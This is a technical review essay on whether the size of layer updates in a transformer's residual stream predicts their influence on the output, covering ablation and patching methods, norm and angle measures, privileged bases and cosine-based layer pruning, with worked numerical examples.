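# Size of representation change in transformers and influence on the output

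## What counts as a change and what counts as influence

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all large language models. It takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each position in the text has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer adds something to that vector, and the prediction depends on the vector after the last layer. The additions range from tiny to large compared with the vector. It is not obvious that the larger ones are more important, though researchers often treat them that way.

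Engineers who want smaller and faster models look for layers they can delete without much harm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, look for the parts responsible for a given behaviour. Size appeals to both groups because a single run of the model yields the size of every addition. Measuring a layer's effect on the output requires changing the layer and running the model again, so testing every layer of a 32-layer model takes 33 runs per text, and a study of single neurons takes far more. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of one common size score to how little computation it needs and to its intuitive appeal, and then shows how it can mislead. In OLMo, an open language model, layer 16 changes the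 direction of its input vector very little, yet deleting that layer lowers accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets.

### From tokens to probabilities

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the computation for a pre-norm transformer, the design of the Llama and Qwen models they study. "Pre-norm" means that each layer rescales a copy of the vector before working on it and leaves the vector itself alone. For a model with $L$ layers the steps are:

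1. The model looks up a starting vector $h_0$ for each token, the embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, as the blogger nostalgebraist describes it in *interpreting GPT*, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 entries.
2. In layer $l$, the attention sublayer computes $a_l = \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h_l))$. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, and it runs one way: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.
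3. The model adds the result to the vector: $\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$.
4. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes $m_l = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$, and the model adds that too: $h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$.
5. After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score per vocabulary token, the logit: $z = \text{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U$.
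6. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

The running vector $h$ at a position is the residual stream. Nothing else connects the layers: *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. The update of layer $l$ is the difference between consecutive residual vectors,

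$$h_{l+1} - h_l = a_l + m_l.$$

"Update" can also refer to the contribution of a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel inside the attention sublayer, or of a single feed-forward unit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) writes the feed-forward output as a sum over units, each of which contributes a fixed vector multiplied by a number, its activation on the current input. A model built like GPT-2 small has 3,072 such units per layer. Not every model family applies attention first and the feed-forward sublayer second. In the Pythia models, Oskin notes, both sublayers start from the same vector, so the feed-forward input does not include that layer's attention update. The difference $h_{l+1} - h_l$ still gives the layer's update.

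Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all the updates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use this to split up the logits. In the model they study the normalisation divides a vector by $\sigma$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which a diagonal matrix $G$ holds. With the embedding included, that gives

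$$z = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_L)}\Big(h_0 + \sum_{l}(a_l + m_l)\Big)\,G\,W_U.$$

If $\sigma$ is held fixed, each update contributes a definite amount to each logit. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum, so removing one very large update also rescales the contribution of every other term.

### Three routes to the output

An update stays in the residual stream, so it reaches the unembedding directly even if no later layer uses it. It can also change the updates that later layers produce at the same position, because they take the altered stream as input. And it can change predictions at later positions, when attention at those positions uses it.

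An update can directly affect the next-token prediction only if it is at the last position in the prompt. In "The Colosseum is in", the effect of an update at "Colosseum" has to pass through at least one attention head to reach the position of "in", as McGrath and colleagues point out.

Csordás and colleagues separated a layer's effect on the current prediction from its effect on later ones. To measure the effect on later predictions, they skipped the layer at a chosen position and all earlier positions, then looked only at the positions after it. In Llama 3.1 70B, on a small sample of school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely affected later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The same late layers did matter for the current prediction.

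### Removing or replacing an update

An update's influence is how much the output would differ if the update were missing or different, and measuring it requires an intervention. Let $Y$ be a number taken from the output, such as the logit of the correct answer. McGrath and colleagues borrow two definitions from causal inference. The total effect of replacing an update $a$ with another vector $\tilde{a}$ is the change in $Y$ when all later layers recompute after the replacement. The direct effect is the change in $Y$ when every other update keeps its original value. With $\sigma$ fixed, the direct effect on the logits is $(\tilde{a} - a)\,G\,W_U / \sigma$, which can be computed without running the layers again. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes measuring the direct effect by running the model as usual, then subtracting the head's output from the stream at the very end and adding the replacement.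 The direct and total effects often differ because later layers respond to the change and partly undo it.

That leaves the choice of $\tilde{a}$. Researchers use the word ablation for replacements that are meant to knock a component out, and three kinds are common:

- Zero ablation sets the update to the zero vector.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on some other text, picked at random.

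The measured influence of an update depends on what replaces it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the update carried about the input text. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement itself causes, either because it carries information about a different text or because it is inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream in a way the network never encountered in training. To keep spoofing small, they introduce optimal ablation, which replaces the update with the constant vector that raises the loss least.

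Indirect object identification is a standard test in which a model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component of GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation on this test was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zeroing. If the argument for optimal ablation is right, nearly nine tenths of the loss from zeroing a typical component in this task comes from zero being an odd replacement value.

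The choice of ablation method also affects rankings of attention heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in the same task by the effect of ablating each one alone, and measures how well the ranking identifies backup heads, which take over when others fail. The ranking scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, where guessing would score 0.5.

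The choice of replacement also affects comparisons of size with influence. Every replacement amounts to adding the vector $\tilde{a} - a$ to the stream, and this vector has the same length as the update only under zero ablation. Suppose a layer writes a long vector that is nearly the same on every text. Zero ablation removes the whole vector, so the layer looks influential, while mean ablation hardly changes anything, so the layer looks idle. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of true and false statements to place every replacement value on one axis, with the component's normal activation at $+1$, its activation on the opposite statement at $-1$, and the midpoint at 0. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this axis depend on the data, so two experiments that use the same method may apply quite different doses.

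Activation patching is more targeted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the second, the model processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced with the one saved from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

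The result of patching depends on the pair of prompts and the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching from an Italian version of the sentence, which would locate where the model represents the language but might not locate where it represents the fact about the city. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one at a time has no effect, so a necessity test misses both.

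All of this takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching is a shortcut that does not rely on the size of the change. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation starts to move towards its replacement, to estimate every component's effect from one backward pass through the network. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, warn that these estimates can be far off because they extrapolate in a straight line and ignore the curvature of the network's response. The errors are concentrated in a few components, with four accounting for 80% of the total in their GPT-2 example.

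### Which change in the output to count

The experimenter also has to choose $Y$. Heimersheim and Nanda review most of the usual candidates, each of which has a known weakness.

| Outcome | What it records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of one token | The raw score of, say, the correct answer | Adding a constant to all logits raises it without changing any probability |
| Logit difference | The correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer | Harm to the wrong answer looks like help for the right one |
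| Probability | The chance of the correct answer | The same change in logit counts for much or little depending on the starting point |
| Top token or task accuracy | Whether the model's best guess changes, or is right | Shows nothing unless the change crosses a threshold |
| KL divergence | The gap between the whole distributions before and after | Includes changes that have nothing to do with the task |

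KL divergence needs a definition. If $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $q$ the distribution after the intervention, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value.

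Different measures of an ablation's effect on the output can disagree. Suppose only two tokens are possible and an ablation moves their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.23 nats (0.31 in the other direction) and the logit difference falls from 2.2 to 0.4, but accuracy does not change because the top token stays the same. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports two such cases, in OLMo and its relative OLMoE, where ablating a group of attention heads shrank the margin between the logits but left the top answer essentially unchanged. Average loss can also hide an effect. In one ablation of Pythia 1B, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that the loss moved by about 2 standard deviations from its baseline, while the target token's logit moved by more than 52.

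Probability can miss the effect of components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda looked at a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of the correct name. In their corrupted runs, that name already had a probability of only 0.03, so the head could not lower it enough to be noticeable, although its effect did show up in the logit difference. Accuracy raises a different difficulty, because removing a component can raise it or lower it. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed block 23 of the Mistral model, accuracy rose by about 25% on a set of mathematics problems and fell by about 6% on a set of coding problems. KL divergence would show a change in both cases, but not whether the change was an improvement. I am therefore wary of any claim that a component "matters" unless the outcome is specified.

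### Length and direction

Whatever outcome is measured, an update's influence depends on its length and on how sensitive the output is in its direction. For small updates, KL divergence is roughly the squared length times the sensitivity. If an update raises every logit by the same amount, the softmax cancels it exactly, so its direct effect on the probabilities is zero however long it is. Updates with little direct effect for their length are common, because the residual stream is used for more than the current prediction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that it must also carry alternative continuations and intermediate results that never directly drive the current token.

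Later layers also amplify changes in some directions more than in others. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) accounts for this in its measure of distance between hidden states. Hinostroza and colleagues give a similar explanation for OLMo's layer 16, which they say makes a subtle change that later layers magnify. Size should predict influence well when the output is about equally sensitive to the directions of the updates being compared, and poorly otherwise.

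The distinction is easiest to see in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by an activation. The directions are the features, and many of them seem to stand for one recognisable thing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes ablating a feature by subtracting its activation times its direction from the stream and letting the model run on. The direction is the same for every text, so the activation determines the length of the change. According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), standard autoencoder training minimises the squared length of the error in the rewritten vector, so it gives equal weight to errors of the same length whether or not they would alter the prediction.

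## Measuring a change by its length and angle

The size of an update can mean its length or how far it turns the stream. Write $u_l = a_l + m_l$ for the update of layer $l$ and $h_l$ for the stream it joins, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l + u_l$. Four measures are in common use:

- Raw length, or norm: $\|u_l\| = \sqrt{\sum_i u_{l,i}^2}$
- Relative change: $\|u_l\| \,/\, \|h_l\|$
- Angular change: $1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = 1 - \dfrac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}$
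- Cosine between update and stream: $\dfrac{u_l \cdot h_l}{\|u_l\|\,\|h_l\|}$

None of these measures involves the output. Raw length also leaves out the stream. Relative change includes the stream's length but not the update's direction. Angular change leaves out changes in the stream's length, and the cosine leaves out the length of the update.

Papers define these measures differently. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, average the angular change over the tokens of a sample text, call the result Block Influence, and delete the layers that score lowest. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) describes Block Influence as a widely adopted baseline for pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE & COMP*, use the same name for the plain cosine, so a high score there marks a layer as redundant. Men and colleagues also compare their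 score with a variant of relative change that divides by the length of the stream after the update instead of before. If an update cancels half of the stream, the usual version gives 0.5 and the variant gives 1.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures distance as the angle itself, divided by $\pi$. For single vectors, this gives the same ranking as angular change, but the rankings of averages can differ. Suppose layer A turns every token's vector by 20 degrees, while layer B turns half of them by 35 degrees and leaves the rest unchanged. A has the larger average angle (20 degrees against 17.5), but B has the larger Block Influence (0.090 against 0.060), because one minus the cosine gives extra weight to large turns. The paper treats distances below 0.2 as a sign of very similar layers, although 0.2 corresponds to 36 degrees, which is not a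 small turn. Nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B fall below that value.

### Where the measures disagree

Take a stream with only two coordinates, currently at $(10, 0)$, and add different updates to it.

| Update | Raw length | Relative change | Cosine with stream | Angular change | Stream length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| (−5, 0) | 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
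| (0, 5) | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.106 | 11.2 |
| (−3, 4) | 5 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.132 | 8.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 10.05 |

Four of these updates have the same length and the same relative change. Two of them change the stream's length without turning it: one increases it by half and the other halves it. The update $(-3, 4)$ shortens the stream and turns it the most, even more than the update at right angles does.

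Relative change and the cosine together determine the angular change. If $r$ is the relative change and $c$ the cosine between update and stream, then

$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}},$$

and for small $r$ the angular change is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} r^2 (1 - c^2)$. Because of the square, angular change exaggerates differences in length: $(0, 5)$ is five times as long as $(0, 1)$ but has 21 times the angular change.

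Csordás and colleagues use the sign of the cosine as a clue to what a layer does. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a positive value that it strengthens what is already there, and a negative value that it erases. They caution that the directions that stand for different things in the stream probably overlap, so a cosine of zero need not mean that the layer writes something new. They also caution that if a layer erases and writes at once, the cosine does not show the new part. For example, the update $(-3, 4)$ has a cosine of −0.6, which suggests erasure, but its new part is longer than the part that erases.

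In Llama 3.1 70B, both measures change near the middle of the network. Relative change is steady through the first half, then drops sharply, most of all for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. The cosine is mostly negative in the first half and turns positive at about the depth where relative change drops. Late updates are therefore small relative to the stream and point partly along it, and both properties keep the angular change small.

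### Why raw length misleads across depth

Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream that does not depend on the stream's length. With RMSNorm, the root-mean-square normalisation used in Llama, $h$ and $3h$ give the same copy. Adding a small update $u$ to $h$ changes that copy in proportion to the part of $u$ at right angles to $h$, divided by the length of $h$, so the same update has less effect on a longer stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that length matters little in the forward pass, though it affects the gradients used in training.

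The stream does get longer, and by a lot. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, its length grows by about 4.5% a layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. With slightly rounder numbers, suppose a layer adds an update of length 5 to a stream of length 100, and the stream then grows by 5% a layer. After 30 layers its length is

$$100 \times 1.05^{30} \approx 432,$$

and the update's share has fallen from 5% to about 1.2%. If a layer at that depth also writes an update of length 5, the two updates have equal raw length, but the late one starts out at 1.2%. It would need a length of about 22 to match the early one's original share. The early update has not necessarily lost its influence, though, because the layers in between read it while its share was larger and may have passed its contents on.

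The norm of the representation often grows from layer to layer, but not always. Chen and colleagues found that it increased at every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with the largest increase, over 70%, in the early layers. In some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, the norm falls in the later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the first token's norm follows a different curve and is one of a few cases of extreme norms.

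*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* found that, in seven models, the stream's length varies little from token to token at a given depth. Within a single layer, raw length and relative change should therefore rank updates in nearly the same order.

Angular change avoids the problem of the growing stream, but it misses the effects of lengthening the stream. If the last layer of an RMSNorm model writes an update parallel to the stream, the final normalisation removes it and the probabilities stay the same. Earlier in the network, a parallel update makes every later update smaller relative to the stream. Deleting a layer therefore leaves the stream too short relative to later updates.

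Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the stream by a constant. They used Block Influence to choose five layers of Llama-3-8B to delete, then measured perplexity, a score for prediction error. The intact model's average was 8.5. Deletion alone raised it to 28.7, while deletion with rescaling raised it to 14.6. Restoring the length doesn't account for all of that improvement, because the procedure with rescaling also recomputed the Block Influence scores after each deletion.

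### Why the stream grows

Part of the explanation is simple geometry. The squared length after an update is

$$\|h + u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot u + \|u\|^2,$$

so even an update at right angles to the stream lengthens it. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that in a space with so many dimensions, successive updates are unlikely to point against the stream consistently enough to offset this.

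However, the stream's length can keep growing exponentially only if the updates themselves get longer with depth. If the updates all had the same length and pointed along the stream, the stream's length would grow linearly with depth. In a randomly initialised pre-norm model, according to a result that Men and colleagues cite, the squared length grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the length grows as the square root of that number.

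*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers a reason for later layers to write longer updates. After $L$ independent updates of length 1, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, and a new layer has to write an update of similar length to overwrite it. Shorter updates can still produce exponential growth. If every update is a fixed fraction $r$ of the stream's length and at right angles to it, each layer multiplies the stream's length by $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$. Growth of 4.5% a layer then requires updates about 30% as long as the stream, while updates parallel to the stream would need to be only 4.5% as long.

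In GPT-2 XL, much of this growth seems to come from the weights. The matrices that determine what attention heads write get larger with depth, at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the feed-forward sublayers are given random vectors normalised to the same length at every depth, their outputs grow between layers 30 and 43 at about the rate seen on real text. One conjecture is that training leads to this growth because it is easier for each layer to write new information a little more strongly, so that it outweighs the old, than to delete the old. Deleting a vector from the stream requires writing its exact negative, which is hard when normalisation has removed the stream's length from the layer's input. The falling norms in some EleutherAI models do not fit this idea well, since the later layers there must be cancelling part of what earlier ones wrote.

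Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, discourages longer updates. Researchers disagree about how far later layers overcome it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that the extra scale comes from the learned gains in the normalisation steps, which many training recipes exempt from the penalty. Figliolia and Millidge think the penalty biases late layers towards weak contributions, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, likewise describe each layer's contribution as progressively diluted. The measurements partly support both sides. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that updates grow more slowly than the stream. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward updates keep pace with the stream, but the attention updates fall behind from about layer 30.

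Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of deep layers to exponential growth in the stream's variance. However, they prove only that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth, assuming that the vectors and weights are normally distributed and independent.

This matters for angular change too, because a layer can score low only because it is late. Suppose the stream consists only of updates of length 1, one from each layer, and each at right angles to the stream it is added to. The fifth update then has an angular change of 0.106 and the sixty-fifth has one of 0.008, although they differ only in position. Men and colleagues derive the same tendency for randomly initialised models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares trained models with a null baseline and attributes the high similarity between neighbouring layers to the architecture rather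 than to a fault in training.

Figliolia and Millidge propose a network that removes the part of each update parallel to the stream and controls the length of what remains. Because every update is then at right angles to the stream, relative change alone determines the angle.

### Whether length depends on the choice of coordinates

All these measures depend on ordinary length being the right way to measure a vector. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, objects that a model's behaviour does not determine a coordinate system for its internal vectors. In the simplest case, a transformer without normalisation, we can multiply the embedding and everything the layers write by any invertible matrix $S$, and multiply by $S^{-1}$ wherever a layer or the unembedding reads. The layers and the unembedding then receive $S^{-1}(Sh)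 = h$, as before, so every probability stays the same. But the squared length of an update $u$ changes from $u^\top u$ to $u^\top S^\top S\, u$.

In the two-coordinate example, let $S$ stretch the second coordinate tenfold. The stream stays at $(10, 0)$ and the update $(5, 0)$ keeps its length of 5, but the update $(0, 1)$ becomes $(0, 10)$ and is now the longer of the two. Its angular change rises from 0.005 to 0.293, although the model's predictions stay the same. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) describes this choice of coordinates as a choice of metric. Block Influence computes its cosine from the ordinary inner product $u^\top v$, but any other metric $M$ gives an inner product $u^\top M v$ and its own cosine. Choosing coordinates $S$ is equivalent to choosing $M = S^\top S$.

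Picozzi also tested this on trained models by randomly stretching their internal coordinates, in ways that left behaviour unchanged, and comparing the models with one another. Their internal distances agreed steadily less, while distances computed from their output probabilities, which are unaffected by any change of coordinates, agreed as well as before.

Real transformers use normalisation, which weakens the objection considerably. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) covers the cases in a proof about what an attacker can learn from a model's outputs. With RMSNorm, the recipe fails for a general $S$, because stretching a vector before normalising it gives a different result from stretching it afterwards. The recipe still works when $S$ is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), which preserves every length and angle. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to rotate the internal vectors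 of language models without changing the output, as a step towards storing them in four bits per number.

The overall scale of the residual stream is also arbitrary in RMSNorm models. Multiplying the embedding and everything the layers write by the same positive constant rescales the whole stream, but normalisation cancels the constant. Comparing raw lengths between two models therefore means little. The rescaling doesn't affect the other three measures.

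LayerNorm, the normalization used in GPT-2, subtracts the average of a vector's entries before rescaling. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this removes the component along one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. An update that adds the same number to every coordinate has a length and can change the direction of the residual stream, but LayerNorm removes it from the input to every later layer and to the unembedding. For models with LayerNorm, it therefore makes sense to subtract the average before measuring lengths or angles.

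Picozzi's remaining objection is that one can still describe the same network in stretched coordinates by also rewriting the normalisation step. The network divides by ordinary length, which is a decent reason to keep the unstretched coordinates, but the output is still more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

### Privileged bases

Evidence also suggests that training favours particular axes, called a privileged basis. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from the observation that a few coordinates of the stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over many coordinates instead.

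Kurtosis is a statistic that equals 3 for a bell curve and is higher when extreme values are common. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis of the residual stream's entries was far above 3. After a random rotation of the same vectors, it was almost exactly 3, as expected for arbitrary axes.

To find the cause of the outliers, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all rotated axes alike, but the outliers remained. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which also ruled out rounding errors in the forward pass. That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the most likely cause, though they did not claim to have proved it. Adam scales each weight's step using a running average of its squared gradients. These squares are taken entry by entry, so they depend on the choice of axes.

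Later work strengthens the case. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's averages in rotated axes, and found that this effectively eliminated the outliers. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The paired models remained equivalent under ordinary gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't test it on the residual stream, because Singh rotated only the query and key weights.

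The coordinates of trained models are therefore not arbitrary. This finding gives only limited support for using length and angle, because the experiments concern rotations, which change neither. The experiments matter more for measures calculated coordinate by coordinate, such as the sums of absolute values that Chen and colleagues used for their magnitudes.

The outliers can distort the cosine. Suppose a stream has 1,280 coordinates, five with the value 20 and the rest with values of 1 or −1. The five account for 61% of the squared length. If a layer left those five unchanged and replaced the other 1,275 values with unrelated ones of the same size, the cosine between its input and output would still be about 0.61.

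## Whether layers that change more matter more

### Deleting the layers that change least

The earliest evidence that layers that change the representation more have more influence on the output comes from pruning. Men and colleagues deleted the layers of Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B one at a time and found that most deletions did little harm. The harmful deletions were mainly those of the first few layers and the last. Layers with a larger angular change tended to raise perplexity more when deleted. Men and colleagues then deleted the quarter of layers with the smallest angular change from four models, without retraining them. The pruned models kept between 85% and 92% of their average score over 13 benchmarks. Llama-2-13B lost 10 of its 40 layers, yet its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell only from 55.0 to 54.7 (52.2 according to the paper's introduction).

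Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted the block of $n$ neighbouring layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, measured by the angle between the stream entering and leaving the block at the last token of each text. They then repaired the model with a little further training, which they call healing. In the Llama 2 family, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly level until 45% to 55% of the layers were gone, then dropped to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

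Gromov and colleagues argue that deleting a layer should have little effect on the output if that layer barely changed the residual stream. The next layer receives nearly the same input as before, so it should add nearly the same update, and the same holds for each later layer. They recognised that errors could build up along the way, so they expected deleting early layers to do more damage than deleting late ones. The argument works only if later layers don't turn small differences into large ones.

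The measured harm from deleting layers depends on the test. The pruned Llama-2-7B kept most of its MMLU score, but its score on XSum, a summarization test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a version of the same model stored with four bits per number, deleting 27% of the layers left MMLU at 43 but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, began to fall as soon as they deleted any layers.

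Successful pruning is also weaker evidence for a size score than it seems, because removing many other sets of layers would have worked too. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. In such models, a score can do well just by avoiding the few critical layers.

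Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last one, which requires no measurement. After healing, this did nearly as well as choosing the block by its angle. Without healing it did much worse, so the angle did carry information about the immediate damage. Hinostroza and colleagues compared choosing layers by measured scores with choosing them at random. When they deleted a quarter of the layers and healed the model, random deletion was competitive. When they deleted half the layers, models pruned by angular change were 31.2% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 20.5% for random deletion.

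Without healing, choosing layers by angular change can work much better than choosing them at random. In *GatePrune*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) deleted only attention sublayers from Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama. With ten sublayers deleted, perplexity was 12.6 when they were chosen by angular change and 355.9 when they were chosen at random. With only one deleted, random choice did slightly better (6.8 against 7.2). A likely reason for the gap at ten is that random choice sometimes removes an early sublayer that the model cannot do without.

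Angular change takes little compute and has a reasonable record for choosing layers to delete, even against more elaborate scores. When Chen and colleagues deleted five layers of Llama-3-8B without rescaling, choosing them by Block Influence gave a perplexity of 28.7, compared with 44.5 for a score based on the size of the layers' weights and 512.8 for a gradient-based estimate of the damage. Only choosing layers by the perplexity measured after deleting each one did clearly better, at 15.5. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* also found Block Influence better than its own per-layer measure for choosing layers to skip.

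### How the smallest change can decide the answer

Hinostroza and colleagues tested the narrower claim that a layer's angular change predicts the damage from removing that layer alone. Their "cosine similarity score" is one minus the cosine, which is the same as angular change, so a low score means the layer's output closely resembles its input. When they write that a layer has low cosine similarity, they usually mean a low score and therefore a high cosine.

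The claim that layers that change more matter more can provably fail completely. For any set of labelled texts in which no two texts are the same, and any small number $\epsilon > 0$, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly and has a middle layer with angular change $\epsilon$, less than that of any other layer. Removing this layer makes the transformer label every text wrongly.

The simplest version of their construction fits in three coordinates and three layers. The unembedding reads the first coordinate as the score of the right answer and the second as the score of a wrong one, and ignores the third. The attention sublayers write nothing. With the sizes of the numbers set to 1 and 100, the stream develops as follows:

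| Step | Stream | Angular change | Stream if layer 2 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | – | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.990 | (0, 1, 100) |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | – |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.990 | (0, 1, 0) |

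The full model gives the right answer a score of 101 and the wrong answer 1. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to multiply, so the right answer scores 0 and the wrong answer scores 1. Layer 1's angular change is nearly 20,000 times layer 2's, but layer 3 erases the number layer 1 writes, and the unembedding would not have used it anyway.

Two conditions make this possible. A later layer has to amplify the small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. Some coordinates also have to be irrelevant to the output, so that other layers can make large changes there without affecting the answer. In this example, the irrelevant third coordinate also makes layer 2's change look small. Without that coordinate, layer 2 turns the stream from (0, 1) to (1, 1), an angular change of 0.293, and has the largest score.

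The table leaves out normalisation, but Hinostroza and colleagues argue that suitable learned gains and shifts can cancel its effect. They also point out that the construction doesn't need one huge coordinate, since many moderately large ones would work too. The proof establishes only that such a transformer exists. They used experiments to investigate how often trained models come close to it.

### What happened in Pythia, Mistral and OLMo

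They removed each layer in turn from three models with 32 layers each and measured accuracy on ten datasets, which covered web text, code, mathematics, instructions and six multiple-choice tests. If $A$ is the accuracy of the full model, $A_{-l}$ the accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing, their measure of influence is

$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\ 0)}{\max(A - r,\ 0)}.$$

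The measure equals 1 if removing the layer reduces the model to guessing, 0 if nothing changes, and is negative if the model improves. The 66% drop from removing OLMo's layer 16 is apparently on this scale, as a share of accuracy above chance. Removing that layer alone brought OLMo down to chance on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions.

Hinostroza and colleagues excluded the first two and last two layers as obvious outliers and correlated angular change with accuracy over the remaining 28. The correlations had magnitudes of 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo. They are printed with a minus sign because the chart plots a loss of accuracy as a negative number. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight line accounts for 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation, respectively.

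They also ranked the 28 layers twice, once by angular change and once by the measured loss. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, counting a difference of even one place as an error. A random ranking of 28 layers would miss the exact rank 96.4% of the time, so angular change did only slightly better than chance on this test. If only large errors count, the share falls to 53.6%.

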